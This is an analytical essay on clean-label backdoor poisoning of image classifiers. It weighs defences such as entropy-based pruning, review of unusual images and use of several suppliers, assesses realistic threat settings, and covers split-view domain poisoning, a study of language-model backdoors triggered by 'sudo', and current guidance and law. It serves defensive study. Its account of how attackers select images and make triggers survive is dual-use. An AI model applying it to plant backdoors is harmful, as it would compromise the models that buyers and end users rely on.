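Defence papers often test clean-label attacks at poisoning rates where random selection works well. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) evaluates SIG with half of the target class poisoned because the attack success rate was only 48% when a tenth was poisoned. The paper also omits the test with 1% of the class poisoned. Skipping low rates is reasonable when the poisoned images are chosen at random, but selecting them makes the attack dangerous at those rates.

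The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label backdoors, though the work it cites for this dates from 2021 and 2022. A second survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), attributes the difficulty to clean-label poison lying close to ordinary data, which defeats label checks and simple spectral filters. It recommends auditing the model's internal vectors more closely and using training methods that resist unwanted shortcuts. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested Checkerboard, the newest trigger, against 19 defences, and none consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy.

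Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, use dataset pruning as a defence. Pruning normally saves computing time by keeping only the images from which a model has most to learn. A model soon becomes certain about images with a trigger, so the same criterion tends to discard them. They measure uncertainty by the entropy

*H*(*x*) = −(the sum of *p*·ln *p* over all classes),

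where *p* is the probability the model gives to each class. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, an image with 0.98 on one class has an entropy of 0.14, and an image with 0.40 has 1.99. The method averages this over many epochs, keeps the images with a high average and trains a new model on them. In each epoch, it also makes the model partly unlearn the uncertain images, which widens the gap between them and the poisoned ones.

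Even standard pruning has some effect. When Zhao and Wressnegger kept the images with the highest EL2N scores, a Blended attack had an ASR of 2% to 6%. But that attack was dirty-label and poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. Selected clean-label images start out hard for the model, so a method that keeps hard images could keep them, depending on how quickly the trigger makes them easy. A test with 500 selected aeroplanes would show whether this happens and be more informative than another test with random ones.

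### Reviewing the most unusual images

A data buyer can compute the same neighbour score as the attacker and inspect the most unusual images of each class first. If the buyer uses the same feature extractor and the triggers do not disturb the ranking, the poisoned images will be at the top of the list.

If an attacker poisons the 500 highest-scoring images in a class of 5,000, a reviewer who looks at the top 500 will, under ideal conditions, see all the poisoned images. If the attacker had chosen 500 at random, the reviewer would see about 50 of them. Reviewing 500 images at ten seconds each takes 83 minutes. The buyer doesn't know which class is poisoned, so they have to review the top tenth of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, which takes about 14 hours, compared with 139 hours for the whole dataset.

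The buyer will probably use a different extractor or value of *k* from the supplier. If their two rankings agree only as well as the neighbour score and EL2N do, then by the earlier rough estimate about a third of the poisoned images would be in the top 500, still three times as many as with random selection. The reviewer doesn't have to find them all, because one recognised trigger is enough to start a search of the remaining images.

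Recognising the poison may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels had not been changed, a result close to chance. A checkerboard patch should be easier to see than faint stripes, and a pattern that recurs across many images should be easier to notice than a single altered picture. However, nobody has tested how well reviewers detect poison when they inspect a set of images with a recurring pattern.

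It is also unknown whether the ranking survives once the triggers are in place. The attacker scores clean images, whereas the buyer sees the poisoned versions. Suppose each clean image has a feature vector of length 1, and the trigger adds the same component of length *b* at right angles to all of them. If two images were a distance *d* apart before, the distance becomes

*d*/(1 + *b*²) if both carry the trigger, and 1 − (1 − *d*)/√(1 + *b*²) if only one does.

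A poisoned aeroplane image might be at a distance of 0.40 from its nearest clean neighbours and 0.60 from the other poisoned images, which are unusual in different ways. With *b* = 0.5, these distances become 0.46 and 0.48, so its score rises and it stays near the top of the list. With *b* = 1, they become 0.58 and 0.30, so the other poisoned images are now its nearest neighbours and its score falls to 0.30, among the ordinary aeroplanes. The poisoned images would then form a tighter group, which a clustering method might detect. Real triggers may not follow this pattern exactly, but measuring their effect would require only a public extractor and a poisoned dataset.

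### Evidence from other kinds of poisoning

Huang and colleagues tested outlier detection against other attacks on CLIP, which is vulnerable even when an attacker poisons only 0.01% of its training data. They found that poisoned images had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. One of their scores divides the distance from an image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour by the corresponding distance for each of its neighbours, and averages the results. A value well above 1 means that the image is more isolated than those around it. Such scores outperformed detectors designed for ordinary classifiers, and cleaning a collection of millions of pictures took less than 15 minutes on four data-centre processors. However, they measured distances between vectors from the model trained on the poisoned data, and selected images in a single class may not be isolated in the same way.

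Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested two relevant filters on CIFAR-10. One discards the images furthest from the average of their class, much like a neighbour score with a very large *k*. It removed 395 of 800 poisoned images and only 1% of the clean ones, which is far better than chance, unlike SPECTRE's similar catch rates. The other filter discards an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. It removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones.

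These poisoned images carried no trigger. The attacker had altered them so that a network would place them next to one particular image of another class. A neighbour vote detects this kind of displacement, whereas an aeroplane with stripes added normally still has other aeroplanes around it. The result also proved fragile when Han and colleagues ran the neighbour vote against three attacks of this type. It caught on average between 19 and 219 of 500 poisoned images, depending on the attack and its strength.

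In malware data, a standard outlier detector caught anywhere from none to all of the poisoned programs, depending on the trigger (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026, *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*).

### Deleting instead of reviewing

A buyer without the resources for the review could delete the most unusual tenth of every class. For CIFAR-10, this removes 5,000 images. In the ideal case, 500 are poisoned and 4,500 are genuine images from the nine unpoisoned classes. If the rankings agree only partly, the buyer also deletes some genuine aeroplanes and leaves some poisoned ones in the dataset.

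Many of the deleted images are hard ones, like those Ben Sorscher and colleagues kept when they shrank ImageNet, so the deleted tenth is not a random sample. A model cannot learn everything in these hard images from the rest. Suppose 40 of the 5,000 aeroplanes are seaplanes. With *k* = 50, each seaplane has at most 39 close neighbours, so its score also includes at least 11 more distant aeroplanes. All 40 may therefore rank near the top of the list, in which case deletion would remove every seaplane from the training set.

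The damage would hardly show in the usual metrics. If the test set contains seaplanes in the same proportion, eight of its 10,000 images show one, and misclassifying all eight lowers clean accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. In a face recognition system, the deleted pictures might be the only ones of a person in poor light or wearing glasses, and that person would notice the errors long before they affected average accuracy noticeably.

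## How exposed are models trained on third-party datasets?

The experiments show what poisoned images of one class can do once they are in a training set. For a deployed model to be at risk, four conditions must hold together:

- One party supplies most of a class, or at least enough of it to alter the number of images the attack needs.
- The buyer trains on these images without a filter or review that finds the poison.
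- The trigger survives what the buyer does to the images, such as shrinking and cropping.
- The attacker can present the trigger to the finished model, and gains something when the model outputs the supplier's own class.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their threat model with face recognition, plant species and private data, but they give no evidence of how common such arrangements are. The easiest condition to meet is probably that the buyer doesn't find the poison, because published filters have a mixed record.

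Resizing is a bigger obstacle than the experiments suggest. CIFAR-10 images are already the size of the model's input, whereas a real supplier would deliver large photographs. If the buyer shrinks a picture from 3,000 pixels across to 224 by averaging neighbouring pixels, each new pixel covers about 13 × 13 old ones, so a 2×2-pixel patch makes up only 2% of one new pixel and practically vanishes. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, such as Checkerboard, averages out to almost nothing. Blended survives, because shrinking a mixture of two pictures gives the same result as shrinking each picture and then mixing them. An attacker using a patch has to make it larger without knowing the final size.

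### Three possible settings

| Condition | Face enrolment | Species photographs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party supplies most of a class | Yes, if people submit their own photographs | Sometimes, for rare or local species | Rarely, because most hospitals see patients with and without a disease |
| The buyer trains on the images | Only if the system retrains on enrolled people | Yes | Yes, or each hospital trains locally |
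| The trigger survives preparation | Likely for a worn object | Depends on trigger and resizing | Depends on trigger and resizing |
| The attacker can present the trigger | Yes, in person | Yes, by uploading a picture | Only with access to the scans |

Face enrolment looks like the best fit, but many current systems do not classify faces into a fixed list of people. A vendor trains a network *g* once, usually on photographs of other people. When somebody enrols, the system stores the feature vector of their photograph *x*ₑ, and it later accepts a new photograph *x* if

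sim(*g*(*x*), *g*(*x*ₑ)) ≥ a fixed threshold,

where sim is the cosine similarity. Enrolment changes no parameters of the network, so poisoned enrolment photographs cannot plant a backdoor in it. At worst they produce a misleading stored vector. The sunglasses example therefore applies only to systems that retrain a classifier whenever people join, which is feasible for a small office but awkward for a system with thousands of users.

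The attack could instead target the vendor's training data. Vendors often train a face-recognition network to classify thousands of people and then discard its output layer. Whoever supplies all the pictures of one of these people is a single-class supplier. But the discarded layer linked the trigger to that person, so the backdoor works only if the network also maps triggered faces close to the vector of somebody enrolled in the customer's system. The PubFig test used a classifier with 50 fixed outputs, so it does not show whether this would happen.

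People who want to deceive face recognition also have simpler methods that don't require access to training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The methods included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a later case, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

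Species photographs satisfy more of the conditions. A buyer can find pictures of a common plant from many photographers, but a species that grows in one valley may have only one regular contributor. That contributor can also upload a picture containing the trigger to the finished classifier. They usually lack a motive, though, because the attack only makes other plants pass as the species they photograph. A hypothetical exception is a timber trader who supplies pictures of a legal wood and wants a protected wood to pass as the same species.

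Privacy rules keep medical images at separate sites, but a hospital that treats a disease also has images of patients without it. It could therefore poison several classes, which would make it a stronger attacker than the single-class supplier. A specialist centre for a rare disease, or a screening programme with almost only healthy participants, comes closer to the threat model. Even then, a careful buyer would avoid taking a whole class from one site, for a reason unrelated to security. If every scan showing a disease came from one hospital, the model could learn to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

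Hospitals may also use federated learning, in which they keep their images, train a shared model locally and send back only the changes to its parameters. As NIST points out, a malicious participant can then poison the model directly, without needing to choose images carefully.

Li and colleagues describe what may be a more common arrangement, in which a company adds images from several online sources to a small private dataset. An attacker who controls one source sees only part of the data, but usually more than one class.

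### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Many buyers do not train from scratch. They take a large pretrained network and adapt it to their own data, which is called fine-tuning. In the cheapest version, the buyer leaves the network *g* as it is and trains only a new output layer. If *w* holds the weights for the target class, adding the trigger changes the score of that class by

*w*·(*g*(*T*(*x*)) − *g*(*x*)).

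If the pretrained network gives an image almost the same vector with and without the trigger, the output layer has little to learn the backdoor from. If the trigger shifts the vectors of all images in the same direction, the backdoor is easy to learn, and the two-feature model describes this case quite well. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on the pretrained network, which the buyer chose and the attacker may not know. If it is a popular public network, the attacker can guess it and would then know much more about the victim model than the threat model assumes.

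A pretrained network can learn the trigger if the buyer fine-tunes all its parameters, and selecting which images to poison still helped when Nguyen and colleagues attacked a ViT that was probably pretrained. Fine-tuning sets are often small, so a supplier of 50 images may control a large share of a class. But few of the supplier's images may be hard for a network already trained on millions of photographs, which would make selection less useful. Nobody has compared selection on the same images with and without pretraining.

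### Who can reach the training data?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about access to their data and models. Of these, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said third parties could. Only 4.7% reported third-party access to both the training data and the inputs of the deployed model, and a backdoor attacker needs both.

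These figures probably understate the exposure to suppliers. Grosse and colleagues asked about access to the final training set, but an attacker can tamper with images before they get there. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from such sources. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only public access. A company that buys images from a contractor could truthfully say that outsiders have no access to its data. The survey ran in mid-2023, mostly among people at European and North American companies. It did not cover whether any class came from a single supplier, which one would need to know to judge how realistic the threat model is.

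Grosse and colleagues criticise attack research for assuming that attackers have too much control. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but few companies in the survey take that share of their data from public sources. This criticism doesn't apply to the selective attacks, which altered at most 2% of CIFAR-10 and about 3% of PubFig. However, they make the unusual assumption that the attacker holds a whole class.

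In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% used no such models. For many companies, a backdoor in the downloaded model may therefore be a greater danger than one in the data they add.

### From possible to documented attacks

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how an outsider could get poisoned images into a dataset. Maintainers of large image collections often publish only a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and users download the pictures themselves. When a domain's registration expires, anyone can buy the domain and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different images. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about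 400 million images.

PubFig, the face dataset Nguyen and colleagues used in their experiments, was also vulnerable. Expired domains had hosted 6.48% of its pictures, and an attacker could have bought enough of them for $1,000 to control at least 0.32% of the pictures, or roughly 190. Like a clean-label attacker, the new owner of a domain cannot change the names attached to the pictures. But the owner can replace a picture with one of somebody else, so the labels only need to stay correct if someone will check them. The pictures on a domain may also show many different people.

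Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result, without poisoning any public dataset. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified the one picture they had targeted. A backdoor has a different aim, because it has to work on any picture with the trigger.

They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. In a collection of three million images, one domain had a new owner and new images, but the owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no malicious changes in a sample of domains from LAION-400M. In a talk on this work, Carlini (2023) said there were about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning and almost no real attacks.

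As a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. They write that six of the datasets now have hashes, but three large ones published after the first version of the paper still don't. PubFig has them, but almost none of the third-party tools for downloading it check them. Strict checking also shrinks the dataset. By August 2022, about 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed noticeably since its release, apparently for harmless reasons such as resizing, so a user who rejected every changed picture would have lost about 45% of the collection.

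Real cases of data poisoning exist, but they look different from the single-class attack. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which companies reported poisoning. A 2026 review by INSS, an Israeli security research institute, lists four prominent cases:

- Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016.
- Researchers showed that Wikipedia and LAION were open to poisoning.
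- The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, tried to influence AI systems.
- Researchers poisoned a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin.

The Wikipedia, LAION and warfarin cases are research demonstrations. PromptRiskDB, which copies the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, has a similar case of a poisoned public dataset. That case is split-view poisoning, and the catalogue classes it as an exercise.

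The nearest real parallel to a supplier who alters correctly labelled pictures is artists who treat their own pictures with a tool called Nightshade. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, includes them among people who deliberately spoil training data as a protest. To a person, the treated pictures still match their captions, but they are meant to make image generators learn wrong associations. Unlike a backdoor attacker, the artists have no trigger to use later.

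As of October 2026, there is no public record of a supplier of one class planting a clean-label backdoor in a deployed model. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a victim who tests only clean accuracy would not notice the backdoor, and a company that did notice might keep it quiet. But the scarcity of incidents despite thousands of papers suggests that most attackers have found easier methods.

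### Does the count or the percentage matter?

A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. The larger models had trained on far more clean text, so the poison made up a much smaller share of their training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that success depends on "the absolute number of poisoned documents, not the percentage". ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the trigger word "sudo" made the model produce gibberish. It extends the result to language models "of any size", but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters.

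The study concerns language models, and its result may not carry over to clean-label image attacks. Ordinary text doesn't teach a model to produce gibberish, so the model has little besides the trigger to associate with that output. In a clean-label attack, the model can also learn the class from its clean images, so the poisoned share of the class should matter, at least for weak triggers.

The image results are mixed. Checkerboard needed only 20 images both in a CIFAR-10 class and in a CelebA-8 class about ten times as large, which suggests that the number of poisoned images matters more than their percentage of the class. On IN-100, however, it needed 40% of the class. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for linear models and two-layer networks. The proof does not cover deep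 image networks, but it is another reason not to treat a low percentage as safe.

The percentage still matters to a buyer who checks a sample. If a share *r* of the images carries the trigger, a random sample of *n* images contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the dataset is a hundred times larger and the attacker still needs only 500 images, the sample must be about 30,000 for the same chance. Sampling by class is much more efficient. If a tenth of one class is poisoned, 29 images from each class are enough, provided that the reviewer recognises the trigger on sight. If the reviewer recognises only 14% of poisoned images, which is about the best rate consistent with the annotator study that Han and colleagues cite, the number rises to about 213 per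 class.

### Official guidance and law

NIST calls clean-label poisoning a realistic threat model, but its example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform and antivirus software assigns the labels. This arrangement is better documented in practice than any of the image examples. NIST considers targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against and recommends access controls, data cleaning, and records that prove where the data came from and that nobody has changed it.

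In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and allied agencies published joint guidance on securing AI data. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarises its three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends measures including digital signatures, tracking of data origins and secure storage. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* notes that the agencies also name split-view poisoning, so official advice now covers an attack studied by Carlini and colleagues. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it.

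The EU's AI Act sets two relevant binding rules for high-risk AI systems, but neither applies yet. Article 15 requires these systems to be resistant to attack, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 10 requires their developers to manage training data properly, which includes its origin. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

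Even then, the Act will not cover all the examples. A plant classifier is unlikely to count as high-risk. The system in the sunglasses example may not either, because the Act treats face recognition that only confirms someone's identity for entry to a building differently from remote identification in a crowd. Medical software is the most likely of the three to fall under Article 15.

### What a buyer can change

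Signatures and hashes prove that a file has not changed since it was signed. They would stop an outsider who breaks into a supplier's storage after signing, or who buys an expired domain, but not a supplier who adds the trigger before signing. A record of who supplied each image still helps against that supplier, because a buyer who finds one poisoned image can withdraw the whole delivery and retrain. The record also removes the supplier's anonymity, which could deter a company with a reputation to protect more than it deters a volunteer with a throwaway account.

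Using several suppliers per class limits how many images one attacker can alter and how freely they can choose them. Suppose the attack needs 250 of 5,000 aeroplane images. With five equal suppliers, the attacker holds 1,000 images and has to poison a quarter of them. Nguyen and colleagues' partial-access experiment suggests that this restriction lowers ASR by only a few points. With 20 suppliers, the attacker holds 250 images and has to poison them all, so they cannot select among them. With 100, the attacker holds only 50, too few for the attack. The protection fails if one person poses as many suppliers, which is easy on an open platform.

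Using several suppliers for a class also lets the buyer compare their images. If faint stripes appear on only one supplier's aeroplanes, a reviewer or a simple classifier may notice. When a single supplier provides the class, the buyer cannot tell a trigger from a feature of that supplier's camera. Comparing suppliers will also cause false alarms, because their images can differ for innocent reasons, especially with medical scanners.

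Trusted reference images help when a strong trigger makes the poisoned images so alike that a review of the most unusual images misses them. If the buyer measures each image's distance to trusted, clean images of the class, the other poisoned images no longer count as neighbours. In the earlier example with *b* = 1, a poisoned image would then score 0.58 instead of 0.30. The buyer needs enough reference images to represent the variety of the class, or every unusual but genuine image will also look suspicious.

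For face enrolment, the buyer's staff can take the reference photographs. This rules out edited files, though staff would also have to ask people to remove sunglasses and similar objects. For a plant that grows in only one valley, the buyer would have to send a second photographer.
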